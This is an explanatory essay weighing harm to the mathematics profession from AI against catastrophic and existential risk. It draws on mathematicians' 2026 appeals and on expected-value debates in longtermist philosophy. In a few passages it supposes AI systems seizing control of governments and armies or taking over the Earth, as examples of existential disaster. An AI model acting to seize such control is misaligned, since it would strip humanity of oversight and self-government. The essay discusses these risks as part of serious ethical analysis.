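# Risks to humanity and harm to professions: which should come first in debates about AI?

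## Two concerns about AI and what it means to rank them

Artificial intelligence (AI) worries people for two different reasons. It may take jobs, pay or purpose from people in particular occupations, such as translators, programmers or mathematicians. Many researchers also fear that it could bring catastrophe to everyone, even human extinction. Legislators, journalists and campaigners have limited time and money for AI, so they argue about which concern should come first. Mathematicians have had to face both at once, and in September 2026 they issued a public appeal about each, five days apart.

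### The appeals of September 2026

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration about harm to their own discipline. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the full text and the names of the signatories, from Pierre Deligne (medallist in 1978) to Yu Deng (2026). Terence Tao, who signed it, explains that the text grew out of a week of discussion among the medallists. They did not consult more widely because they thought the matter too urgent.

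The medallists object to how AI companies use famous unsolved problems as benchmarks, meaning tests of how capable a new model is. They argue that the goal was always understanding, and that a solution used to be a sign of it. Whoever solved a famous problem had almost always found a new method, which other mathematicians then worked through in talks, discussions and simplifications until a student could learn it from a textbook. Once a company can produce a solution directly, announce it in a hurry and move on to the next problem, the solution no longer shows that understanding has grown. The medallists add that rushed announcements leave out earlier work by other people, which raises questions of plagiarism, and that ideas conceived by AI would never fully develop without mathematicians willing to work on them and pass them on.

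The word "misalignment" in their title comes from AI safety research, where a misaligned system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. The medallists apply it to people, meaning that the companies and the mathematicians want different things from mathematics. They present this as part of a wider problem that affects other professions and "the whole of society". The wider danger they describe is that people will lose sight of what their work was for, and they do not mention extinction.

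The medallists' request is rather vague. They want mathematicians, AI companies and society at large to address these issues urgently, but they don't say how. They do not demand a halt to AI, as Cornelißen points out in the German trade press in *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (2026), and they grant that AI could speed up genuine understanding. The vagueness annoyed some readers who shared the worry. In one of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), the postdoctoral researcher Levent Doğan complains that universities and journals have rewarded the sheer production of papers for decades, and that 25 Fields medallists wasted a chance to press for something better. Still, more than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September. Timothy Gowers, a medallist who declined to sign, agrees that there is a crisis but analyses it differently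 in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026).

On that same 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows or Foreign Members of the Royal Society, the United Kingdom's academy of sciences, sent its president an *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*. They expressed "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and its implications "for humanity and civilisation", and said that none of them had significant involvement with AI companies. A covering note, *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026), went online the same day. Almost 200 researchers had signed within a day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). By November, another 500 mathematicians had endorsed the letter, according to Luckhurst's *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (2026).

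The Fellows made a more definite request than the medallists. They wanted the Royal Society to publicly call the situation an emergency and to use its authority to bring that judgement to the government and the media. The fullest account of their reasons is in a Ukrainian summary of the press coverage, Коваленко's (2026) *МАТЕМАТИКИ ГОВОРЯТЬ ПРО НАДЗВИЧАЙНУ ЗАГРОЗУ ВІД ШІ* ("Mathematicians speak of an emergency threat from AI"). The Fellows argued that if AI had improved this fast in mathematics, people should take seriously the possibility that it could improve as fast in cyberattack, the control of autonomous weapons, the design of biological and chemical agents, and disinformation. They feared that society would lose its chance to respond if it waited until the harm was obvious to everyone. They proposed neither a plan for regulation nor a moratorium. The Society held a conference on mathematics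 and AI in October, but Luckhurst doubts that this was the response the signatories wanted.

### What had happened in mathematics

Both groups were reacting to the same few months. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set AI developers ten problems from their own unpublished research, each with a proof of about five pages. The best system, Google DeepMind's Aletheia, solved six. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an American institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, describes the test in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) and suspects that other mathematicians were as surprised as he was. In May, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, according to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026).

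On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had worked on it for some 90 years. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, responded with a chronology that divided the credit differently. The medallists' declaration appeared three days after OpenAI's announcement. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, calls the week perhaps the most consequential in the history of mathematics. That week, prominent mathematicians also launched an Association for Human Mathematics, which they had begun to plan before the Navier–Stokes news. Tao, who had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier, now wrote that the companies were racing to build powerful autonomous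 systems "regardless of their actual value to society".

These events raised different concerns for the medallists and the Fellows. If OpenAI had spent two years on its Navier–Stokes proof, cited everyone, and sent its staff round the world to explain the method in seminars, much of the medallists' complaint would have gone away. The Fellows' complaint would have remained in full as long as the models were improving just as fast, because they were frightened that the models had gone in three months from roughly the level of a strong student to solving several open research questions. If progress had instead stopped on 12 September, the Fellows could have relaxed a little, but the medallists would still have faced companies with machines that could produce proofs faster than anyone could digest them.

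The two appeals have different subjects but do not contradict each other, and at least one prominent person backed both. Tao signed the medallists' declaration, and in his introduction to Green (2026), *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, he says that he also supports the Fellows' letter but was ineligible to sign it because of his collaborations with the AI industry. In the post itself, the number theorist Ben Green presents mathematicians as independent witnesses to how quickly AI is advancing, a claim about what they can see that has little to do with what they stand to lose.

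### The Leiden Declaration and Avigad's distinction

Three months earlier, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) had brought together mathematicians' professional and social worries in one document. It was published on 2 June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, the discipline's world body. The declaration grew out of a September 2025 conference in Leiden, attended by about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists. A working group of 16 then spent eight months on the text. The declaration's *Signatories* page lists 4,443 names.

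Most of the text concerns the profession. The working group fears that:

- AI produces plausible but wrong proofs that reviewers struggle to tell from right ones;
- models trained on published papers return ideas without naming the people who had them;
- hiring and funding will come to favour whoever uses AI, and whatever problems AI happens to suit;
- companies announce results by press release, before anyone can check them;
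- technology companies, and no longer mathematicians, will end up steering research.

Scientific American reported that journals were already receiving more AI-written proofs than they could vet. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the International Mathematical Union's publishing committee, told the magazine that AI could be extremely useful, but that its usefulness was "kind of getting small compared to the huge mess around it".

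After the professional threats, the working group turns to warfare, mass surveillance, political disruption and environmental damage. It warns mathematicians that by failing to act they risk becoming complicit in technologies "which threaten much more than the practice of mathematics". Its recommendations also cover both the profession and wider society. It asks individual mathematicians to disclose their use of AI and withdraw from harmful work, learned societies to insist on peer review, governments to regulate the industry, and companies to let their employees speak freely. Some signatories clearly wanted this breadth. Jennifer Duncan, of the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid, wrote in a comment on the Leiden Declaration that mathematicians should worry about changes in society as well as in academic life.

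When a document raises both kinds of concern, a summary of it can leave one out. The London Mathematical Society's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a short notice that summarised the declaration for members on the day it came out, covered reliability, attribution, peer review and the role of companies, and mentioned regulation in general terms, but omitted warfare and surveillance. A single short notice is weak evidence, but it shows how easily a professional body can keep the professional concerns and drop the others.

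The Leiden group's social concerns also differ from the Fellows' concerns, and its declaration does not mention extinction. The two texts disagree about AI's abilities too. The Leiden group advises governments not to believe the hype and calls it misleading to measure a product's general reasoning by its success at particular mathematical tasks, whereas the Fellows treat success in mathematics as a warning about other fields. Timing may explain part of this difference, since the Leiden text describes AI as it stood in May and the Fellows wrote after Navier–Stokes. The rest is a disagreement about how far ability in mathematics carries over to other fields.

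Avigad separates concerns about AI in general from concerns about what AI will do to mathematics. His general concerns include AI's social, economic and environmental effects, its effect on people's ability to think for themselves, and whether it is wise to entrust "our lives and livelihoods" to systems that nobody fully understands or controls. His concerns about mathematics include the loss of students, teaching and jobs.

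The distinction is useful, but it sorts concerns by whom they affect and ignores how serious they are. The electricity consumption of data centres is a general concern, as extinction is, but it is far less serious. Particular concerns can also add up to a general one. One profession losing its work is a particular concern, but if forty do, it becomes one of the general economic effects on Avigad's list. Ranking the fate of professions against the fate of humanity therefore requires narrower terms than "particular" and "general".

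### Occupational harm, catastrophic risk and existential risk

*Occupational harm* is the loss of jobs, pay, training routes, standing or worthwhile work that the members of one occupation suffer. It can happen without anyone being sacked. In 2024 Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student, and the Fields medallist Maryna Viazovska began to translate one of her proofs, about the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions, into a form that a computer can check. Nobody doubted the proof, but the volunteers who joined them wanted to understand it better and to build a library that others could use. Early in 2026 they learned that a company called Math Inc., which had helped them in November and then gone silent, had finished the job with its own AI. As Avigad tells it, the team worried that people would now consider the project done and that nobody would have a reason to turn the machine's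 long-winded code into something useful. The company has since agreed to credit the team and help improve the code, so the damage may turn out small. But the team stood to lose worthwhile work, and the students among them stood to lose part of their training. Viazovska later signed the medallists' declaration.

*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of an event that kills or gravely harms a large share of humanity. If a terrorist group used AI to design a virus that killed a tenth of the world's people, that would count as a catastrophe even if the survivors rebuilt everything within a century.

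*Existential risk* is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If AI systems permanently took control of the world's governments and armies, that would be an existential disaster even if everyone survived and had enough to eat.

Catastrophic and existential risks overlap, and extinction is both. A virus that killed a tenth of humanity would be catastrophic, but not existential if the survivors recovered. The difference matters for ranking because some arguments for putting humanity first appeal to all the future people who would never live, and these arguments apply with full force only to existential risk. The Fellows' phrase "humanity and civilisation" could cover either kind of risk.

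Journalists stretch the word "existential" even further. The title of Luckhurst's article asks whether AI is an existential threat to *mathematics*, meaning to a profession and its way of life. This usage is natural enough, but even the complete end of a profession is occupational harm, and calling it existential makes it sound like the risk to humanity that people want to compare it with.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are the wrong labels

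The distinction between risks to humanity and harm to professions is different from the one between long-term and near-term risks, though people often treat them as the same, with extinction as the long-term risk and lost jobs as the near-term one. The second distinction sorts harms by when they occur, and the worst harms will not necessarily come last.

Before the Fellows' letter, AI executives had warned, in Luckhurst's account, of a 10 per cent chance that the technology would lead to human extinction in the next decade. That figure is a judgement, but anyone who believes it thinks extinction could come before a student starting a doctorate this year gets a permanent post. A profession, by contrast, can decline slowly. University mathematicians owe many of their jobs to the courses they teach for engineers, computer scientists and business students. Avigad expects demand for these courses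 to shrink as AI does the homework, though perhaps not overnight, and warns that it will be hard to recover once it has gone. A department that stops replacing professors as they retire could take thirty years to disappear.

The labels mislead by suggesting an argument that may not apply. It would make some sense to deal with current harms first and leave the risk of catastrophe to better-informed successors if catastrophe were a century away. But if it could come within ten years, that reason for delay no longer holds, and anyone who wants to put occupational harm first needs a different reason.

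### Three meanings of "prioritise"

When someone says that debate should prioritise risks to humanity, they may mean any of three things.

They may mean that preventing a catastrophe has more *moral weight*, because a catastrophe would be worse than the ruin of a profession. They may mean that catastrophe should get more *time in debate*, with newspapers, parliaments and conferences discussing it more than they discuss jobs. Or they may mean that it should get more *resources*, with governments, charities and researchers spending more money and working hours on preventing it.

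Knowing which problem is worse doesn't settle which should get more time and money, or which should be debated more. Most people would agree that a large asteroid strike would be worse than a year of bad school dinners, but a town council can still sensibly spend its evening on the dinners, because it can change the menu and can't move an asteroid. How much time and money a problem should get depends on how bad it is, what people can do about it, and how many others are already working on it. A problem may also need a lot of public debate but little spending, for instance when the remedy is a ban.

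The mathematicians' appeals seem to conflict less once the different meanings of "coming first" are separated. The Fellows asked for time in debate because they wanted an announcement that would reach government and the media. They did not ask anyone to move money from one cause to the other, or to talk less about the profession. The medallists also wanted attention, and they wanted companies to behave differently. Nobody in either group ranked the other group's concern below their own.

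The best-known use of "priority" in this field is just as limited. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that many leading AI researchers and executives signed in 2023, calls for reducing extinction risk from AI to be "a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. This makes it one priority among several. The statement doesn't specify whether priority means more weight, more discussion or more money, and it doesn't mention jobs. The Center's introduction describes a broad spectrum of "important and urgent" risks from AI and explains that people were finding it difficult to raise the most severe ones, which is a complaint about time in debate.

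### Strict and weighted priority

A person who has settled on one of these meanings must still decide how much priority to give the higher concern. Under *strict priority*, the lower concern counts only when the higher one is not at stake. Philosophers call this lexical priority because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Under *weighted priority*, both concerns always count, but the higher one counts more.

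A little arithmetic brings out the difference. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe under some policy and *h* the number of careers that the policy ruins. A believer in strict priority compares *p* first and looks at *h* only to break a tie. A believer in weighted priority picks the policy with the lower total of

*W* × *p* + *h*,

where *W* is the number of ruined careers that this person would count as equally bad as one catastrophe.

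Suppose policy A ruins 10,000 more careers than policy B but makes catastrophe less likely by one in a billion. Under strict priority, A is better, and would still be better if it ruined ten million more careers than B. Someone who instead weighs a catastrophe as heavily as a trillion ruined careers (*W* = one trillion), which is more than a hundred for every person alive, would value the extra safety at a trillion divided by a billion, or 1,000 careers. That is less than the 10,000 additional careers A ruins, so they would choose B. If A made catastrophe less likely by one in a thousand, they would value the extra safety at a billion careers and choose A. The two kinds of priority therefore agree when the difference in risk is large but can disagree when it is tiny.

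Under strict priority, the fate of a profession could decide between two AI policies only if both carried exactly the same risk of catastrophe. That would hardly ever happen, because almost any policy on AI might shift the risk by some minute amount. A defender can reply that nobody can estimate a difference of one in a billion, so such differences should count as ties. This is a sensible repair, but it requires a threshold, and people will disagree about where it lies.

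The formula also separates disputes about how much catastrophe matters from disputes about how likely it is. Someone who cares little about catastrophe compared with careers (a low *W*) may support the same policy as someone who cares about it enormously but thinks it very unlikely (a low *p*). Only the second person would change sides on hearing new evidence about what AI systems can do.

A hypothetical head of a mathematics department has read both of the September appeals and thinks extinction would be far worse than the end of her profession. She therefore gives it more moral weight, but not strict priority, since she would not close the department to reduce the risk by one part in a billion. At the next staff meeting she spends two hours on doctoral training and none on extinction, because the meeting can change the training but has no power over AI companies. That evening she gives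 a month's salary to a group that works on preventing AI catastrophes and nothing to the fund for her own discipline. She can consistently put humanity first in moral weight and in her donations while putting her profession first in debate.

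## The case for putting risks to humanity first

People who put risks to humanity first often start by pointing out that a profession needs people to practise it. If AI killed everyone, no one would be left to teach, study or read mathematics, so even a mathematician who cared only about mathematics would have reason to fear extinction. A large enough catastrophe would destroy whatever the Fields medallists want to protect, along with everything that everyone else values.

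David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* recounts how the philosopher Derek Parfit, in 1984, compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everybody. Parfit thought the second many times worse, because it would also end every art and science and prevent all the lives that might have followed. About 80 million people would remain after the first war, and with a few surviving libraries they could teach themselves mathematics again.

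*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) calls extinction a persistent state, one that the world, once in it, would almost certainly stay in for an extremely long time. The loss of a profession is easier to undo. Avigad fears that demand for university mathematics will be hard to recover once it has gone, but a later government could reopen departments and a later generation could learn from the books. Society can therefore learn by trial and error how AI affects mathematicians, which it can't do with extinction. The contrast has limits, since a 50-year-old translator who loses her career may never get it back, and people might recover from a catastrophe that left survivors.

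This does not make extinction the most likely way for human mathematics to end. A mathematician might care only about her subject, and think AI has a 40 per cent chance of ending human mathematics through ordinary competition and a 2 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. She should then worry mostly about competition. She would have reason to put humanity first only if she also cared about the other eight billion people, and the argument would then depend on numbers.

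### Comparing expected values

The usual way to compare a small chance of a huge loss with a likely smaller one is by expected value. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, give the standard recipe: list the possible outcomes, multiply the value of each by its probability, and add up the results. In symbols,

expected value = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ,

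where each *p* is a probability and each *v* is the value of the outcome that goes with it.

Here is an illustrative case. A government can afford one of two measures, which cost the same. One would cut the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. With 8 billion people alive, it would save

0.00001 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000 expected lives.

The other would certainly save 20,000 careers that AI would otherwise have ruined. If losing a career is as bad as losing a fifth of a life, that measure is worth

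20,000 × 0.2 = 4,000 lives.

The first measure has twenty times the expected benefit of the second. The 80,000 people it saves are an average across all cases. The money saves everyone in one case out of 100,000 and makes no difference in the rest, so nobody could ever point to the 80,000 people it saved.

The two measures would be equally good if the first cut the risk by 0.00005 percentage points, or one in two million (4,000 divided by 8 billion).

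The figures for careers are invented, but the cut in risk matches one that Greaves and MacAskill suggest. They take a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, which they consider highly conservative, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would cut that chance by at least a hundredth, or 0.001 percentage points. They admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence of how much good such spending does.

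### Which assumption matters most

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Expected lives saved by cutting the risk | Worth of the careers saved, in lives | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80,000 | 4,000 | 20 |
| A career counts as half a life | 80,000 | 10,000 | 8 |
| A career counts as a whole life | 80,000 | 20,000 | 4 |
| The measure saves 200,000 careers | 80,000 | 40,000 | 2 |
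| The catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2 |
| The cut in risk is a hundred times smaller | 800 | 4,000 | 0.2 |

Two of these assumptions can vary only within limits. Few people think losing a career is worse than dying, so giving careers more weight can't close the gap by itself. A profession also has a limited number of members, and the measure would have to save 400,000 careers to close the gap.

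The cut in risk has no comparable limit. Well-informed people might think that $1 billion would lower the risk by one in 100,000, by one in 10 million, or not at all. The example therefore depends mainly on how much the measure lowers the risk. The overall chance of catastrophe matters less directly. It limits how much a measure can lower it, since a risk smaller than 0.001 percentage points can't fall by that amount. But a high risk gives the government no reason to choose the first measure if no one can reduce it.

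The comparison also assumes that losses to different people can be added together, and that enough ruined careers can equal a death. Some philosophers reject this.

### People alive now and people who may live later

Everyone in the example is alive today, so nobody needs a theory about future generations to accept it. Shulman and Thornley make the same point about public policy in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, where they argue that the case for preventing catastrophes rests on the cost-benefit analysis governments already use.

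Still, at $1 billion for 80,000 expected lives, cutting the risk costs $12,500 a life. Greaves and MacAskill put the cost of saving a life with anti-malarial bednets at about $4,000, so on these figures a donor who cares only about people now alive should buy bednets. The gap may be wider, because a catastrophe late in the century would mostly kill people not yet born. It could also be narrower, or reverse, if the chance of an AI catastrophe is well above the deliberately low figure of 0.1 per cent. At 1 per cent, the cost would drop to $1,250 a life.

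A government usually judges a safety measure by comparing its cost with what the government would pay to protect its own citizens. Suppose a country of 300 million people will spend up to $5 million to prevent one expected death at home. If a $1 billion measure reduces risk enough to save 3,000 of its citizens in expectation, the country values that benefit at $15 billion. Its government should pay for the measure, even though a charity could save more lives elsewhere with the same money.

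Counting future people greatly increases how much a catastrophe could cause us to lose. *Longtermism* is the view that we should be particularly concerned to make the far future go well. Greaves and MacAskill defend a stronger version, on which the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. By "far future" they mean roughly everything more than a century away. A longtermist can still think that the catastrophe may come within ten years, since she fears losing all the time after it.

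Their most cautious estimate is that 100 trillion people are still to live, assuming 10 billion people live in each century for a million years. On that estimate, the same 0.001-point cut saves a billion expected lives instead of 80,000. Their main estimate is a trillion trillion future lives, because it allows for some chance that humans settle other planets or that conscious digital minds exist.

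In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) quotes a similar calculation from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Bostrom imagined Earth supporting a billion people at a time for another billion years, or 10,000 trillion lives of a hundred years each. He concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives.

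These sums rely on a disputed view about people who never exist. On *person-affecting* views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Extinction would be bad for the people it killed, but it would not be worse for the trillions who were never born, because they would never exist. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the case for preventing extinction may fail on such views, but reply that AI could also make the future much worse without causing extinction. For example, a dictator might use superintelligent AI to make his rule permanent, and large numbers of people would then live badly under it. Most person-affecting views can count that as a loss. Greaves and MacAskill also concede that their argument fails for anyone who gives even modestly less weight to a benefit simply because it comes later, though they say that almost all moral philosophers refuse to do this.

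### Do tiny probabilities take over?

With a trillion trillion lives at stake, the cut in risk that would match 20,000 careers shrinks to about four chances in 10²¹, a 1 followed by 21 zeros. A government that followed this arithmetic would let a profession collapse to reduce the risk by that tiny amount. Many people who accept expected-value reasoning in ordinary cases think something is wrong with it here.

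Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the worry with a story. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers a hundred years with a probability 0.1 per cent lower again. Each swap multiplies the years by ten for a tiny extra risk, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket offers an unimaginably long life but has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and you die that night.

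You can respond in three ways, and Beckstead and Thomas find a problem with each. You can be *reckless* and accept that the last ticket was better than the first. You can be *timid* and hold that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny loss of probability. Or you can deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Timidity leads to odd choices, even though it sounds like common sense. Suppose a raffle has a one-in-ten chance of setting off a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to make the machine save 10,000, except that 1 per cent of the time it will malfunction and save only 999. Almost anyone would agree. She then offers 100,000 lives, with 998 in the event of a malfunction, which is better still. After a thousand such improvements, the machine saves an astronomical number of people when it works and nobody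 when it malfunctions. The chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent. A timid person who thinks that no number of lives could make up for that drop must have refused one of the improvements along the way, although each seemed clearly worth accepting.

Simply ignoring all very small probabilities doesn't work either, because what counts as small depends on how finely you describe the outcomes. A 50 per cent chance of ten happy years is large. But those years could go in millions of slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability.

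Greaves and MacAskill call this objection one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail, and they don't think anyone can settle it yet. But they point out that the probabilities for society as a whole aren't so small. One in 100,000 is ten times the risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a helmet. They are less confident about individuals, because a donor who gives $10,000 might lower the risk by only one in ten billion.

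This reply works for the version of the argument that counts only living people, where the break-even cut in risk was one in two million, about half the risk of that bicycle ride. The objection is stronger against using a trillion trillion future lives to justify a measure that almost certainly won't make any difference.

### Does the argument overstate the value of cutting risk?

Thorstad accepts expected value reasoning and the importance of future people, but argues that longtermists overestimate the value of surviving this century. He says they count the whole future as the benefit, although humanity would still have to survive the next century and the one after.

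In *High risk, low reward* he starts with a simple model. Every century of human life has the same value *v* and carries the same risk of extinction *r*. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is then (1 − *r*)ⁱ, and the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

The future is worth only four centuries of human life if the risk is 20 per cent a century, but almost a thousand if it is 0.1 per cent.

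If we cut this century's risk, *r*, by a fraction *f* (0.5 if we halve it), our chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and whatever follows, where *v* is the value of one century. The expected gain is the product of the two, *f* × *v*, which doesn't depend on *r*. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut raises our chance of surviving this century by more, but a later disaster is also likelier, so surviving is worth proportionally less. Even removing this century's risk completely would therefore gain us only the value of one century.

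That is awkward for people who believe both that the risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. With 10 billion lives and a 20 per cent risk in every century, the 0.001-point cut would save 0.00001 × 10 billion ÷ 0.2 = 500,000 expected lives over all future time. Thorstad's assumptions therefore reduce Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of a billion by more than 99.9 per cent, but 500,000 is still 125 times the 4,000 that the careers were worth.

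In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad applies the same reasoning to Bostrom. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting another billion years, the risk in each century must fall below about two in a million. Several well-known estimates of the risk this century are around 15 to 20 per cent. The reduction Bostrom presents as minute could therefore require an enormous cut in the risk per century, repeated through millions of centuries that nobody alive can influence.

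Thorstad also doubts that so many future people will exist. He cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that if birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman, no more than 20 to 30 billion people will be born from now on. Cutting the risk to 30 billion people by 0.001 percentage points would save 300,000 lives in expectation. That is far fewer than the longtermists' totals but more than the number saved among people now alive.

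Longtermists can answer that the risk won't stay high. On the *time of perils* hypothesis, humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives it. Thorstad agrees that this could restore the astronomical value if the period is short and the later risk is very low. He compares someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of one weekend with someone who faces that chance every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she had better enjoy the time she has.

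His figures show how much the value of reducing the risk depends on these conditions. Suppose we cut a 20 per cent risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent. If the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01 per cent a century, the cut is worth 160 centuries of human life. If it falls only to 1 per cent, the cut is worth 1.6 centuries. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, the cut is worth a tenth of a century, whichever of those levels the risk later falls to.

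Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting a safe future weak. He argues that colonies on other planets would protect humanity against an asteroid, but that a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth could easily defeat a few settlers on Mars. He leaves aside the suggestion that advanced AI would end the dangerous period by managing the other risks, because it raises too many questions for one paper. This omission matters here because anyone who thinks that AI will soon either destroy humanity or make it safe believes that the dangerous period will be short.

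One online reply, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues more simply that Thorstad's conclusion requires near certainty that the risk will never fall to almost nothing. The figures above support this. If the scenario worth 160 centuries has a 1 per cent chance and the one worth a tenth of a century has a 99 per cent chance, the expected value is about 1.7 centuries, seventeen times what it would be without the optimistic scenario. The reply relies on an unlikely, enormous payoff, as the devil did, though 1 per cent is a much less troubling probability than one in 10²¹.

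Thorstad shows that the far future is worth less on some plausible assumptions, but he doesn't try to show that risks to humanity matter less than harm to a profession. He compares them with global health and poverty. He also grants that some measures against these risks may be worth taking for the sake of people alive today. If they are, his arguments do little against them.

### Can anyone tell which actions lower the risk?

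Both the careful and the astronomical versions of the argument assume that the government knows whether its measure will help or do harm. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of well-meaning people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future. They might have tried to spread Christianity by force, when supporting science would have done far more good. People who try to shape the effects of AI today could be making equally large mistakes.

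Measures meant to protect humanity can also backfire. Thorstad reports that leading writers on existential risk oppose research into deflecting asteroids, because armies or mining companies could use the same technology to send one towards the Earth. Slowing AI down might have a similar drawback. Greaves and MacAskill fear both an AI that seizes control and an authoritarian state that builds superintelligence first. A democracy that slowed its own companies to guard against the first danger could make the second more likely.

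Suppose the government in the example thinks its measure will cut the risk by 0.001 points with probability *q*, and otherwise raise it by the same amount. The expected benefit is 80,000 × (2*q* − 1) lives, which is zero at *q* = 50 per cent and exceeds the careers measure's 4,000 lives once *q* is above 52.5 per cent. So the government needs to be only slightly more likely to lower the risk than to raise it, but if it is slightly more likely to raise it, the measure will do great harm on average.

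Greaves and MacAskill reply that it is too pessimistic to assume that AI safety research is at least as likely to backfire as to succeed. They add that a society that doesn't know what works can fund research to find out, or save its money until it knows. This is a good answer for technical research with a clear aim, but it is less convincing for a public campaign like the one the Royal Society Fellows asked for. Calling AI an emergency could lead to sensible safety rules, or it could persuade rival governments that they must build the most powerful systems first. Someone who wants more public debate about extinction has to explain why sensible rules are the likelier result.

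### Why scale does not establish strict priority

If all these replies succeed, the argument supports giving catastrophe much more weight than careers, but it doesn't support strict priority, because expected value is a way of weighing harms against each other. If a career is worth a fifth of a life, the death of 8 billion people is as bad as 40 billion ruined careers. Counting 100 trillion future people as well raises the figure to about 500 trillion, which is still finite.

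A defender of strict priority could say that extinction is infinitely bad. But Beckstead and Thomas show that, once infinite values are allowed, reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite gain, however tiny, above every guaranteed finite one. The defender could instead say that no number of ruined careers could be as bad as a catastrophe. That is a separate moral claim, and the size of the world's population is not evidence for it.

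The scale of a risk also gives no guidance when a decision has no foreseeable effect on that risk. A mathematics journal deciding whether to make authors disclose their use of AI might change the fate of humanity through some long chain of accidents. Greaves and MacAskill think such unforeseeable effects plausibly cancel out in everyday choices like this one, since they are as likely to be good as bad. If so, the journal can decide based on how the rule would affect authors and readers.

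Greaves and MacAskill themselves do not argue for strict priority. Their thesis covers the decisions they consider most important, such as how a society spends money it could use for any cause, or which career a graduate chooses. It also depends on how little the world now spends on the far future. They are unsure whether it would hold if the best long-term projects already received a tenth of the world's income, since each extra pound would then probably do less good. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, likewise say the standard case concerns a small set of risks, in a small set of choices, given current levels of spending.

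Even in those choices, Greaves and MacAskill do not think the future overrides everything else. They say their view would not have justified the guillotine, even if the French Revolution had made the world more democratic in the long run. Some acts may be wrong whatever good they do, and people can nearly always achieve much the same good in another way.

A democratic government has a further reason to avoid strict priority. Shulman and Thornley think the best-known longtermist argument "overshoots", because it implies that we should lower the risk of existential catastrophe even if the present generation must make extreme sacrifices. They conclude that democratic governments can't base their policy on it. A government that adopted strict priority would face the same problem even if it cared only about people alive today.

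## The case for treating harm to a profession as a serious matter in itself

A lost career matters even if a catastrophe would be far worse, so we need to decide how much weight to give the career. The earlier calculation valued it at a fifth of a life, but that figure was invented, and it covers only the loss to the person whose career ends. People who defend professions object that much of what a profession loses belongs to no single member, and that compensation would not restore it.

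### What a profession loses besides wages

Suppose a government paid every mathematician a full salary for life while AI did the mathematics. None of them would be poorer, but many would still feel robbed. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, the mathematician Matt Baker thinks his colleagues value the sense of illumination that comes with proving a theorem, each other's company, teaching and mentoring, and their position as curators of a body of knowledge thousands of years old. Baker himself uses AI to prove theorems, write software and proofread exams, and he would be thrilled with it if things stayed as they are now.

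His colleague Josephine Yu told him that when she does research, she feels in conversation with people who worked centuries ago. She compares AI-generated mathematics to a favourite band releasing an album of AI-generated songs, which others might buy but she would not. She also fears that AI is "burning the ladders for the next generation".

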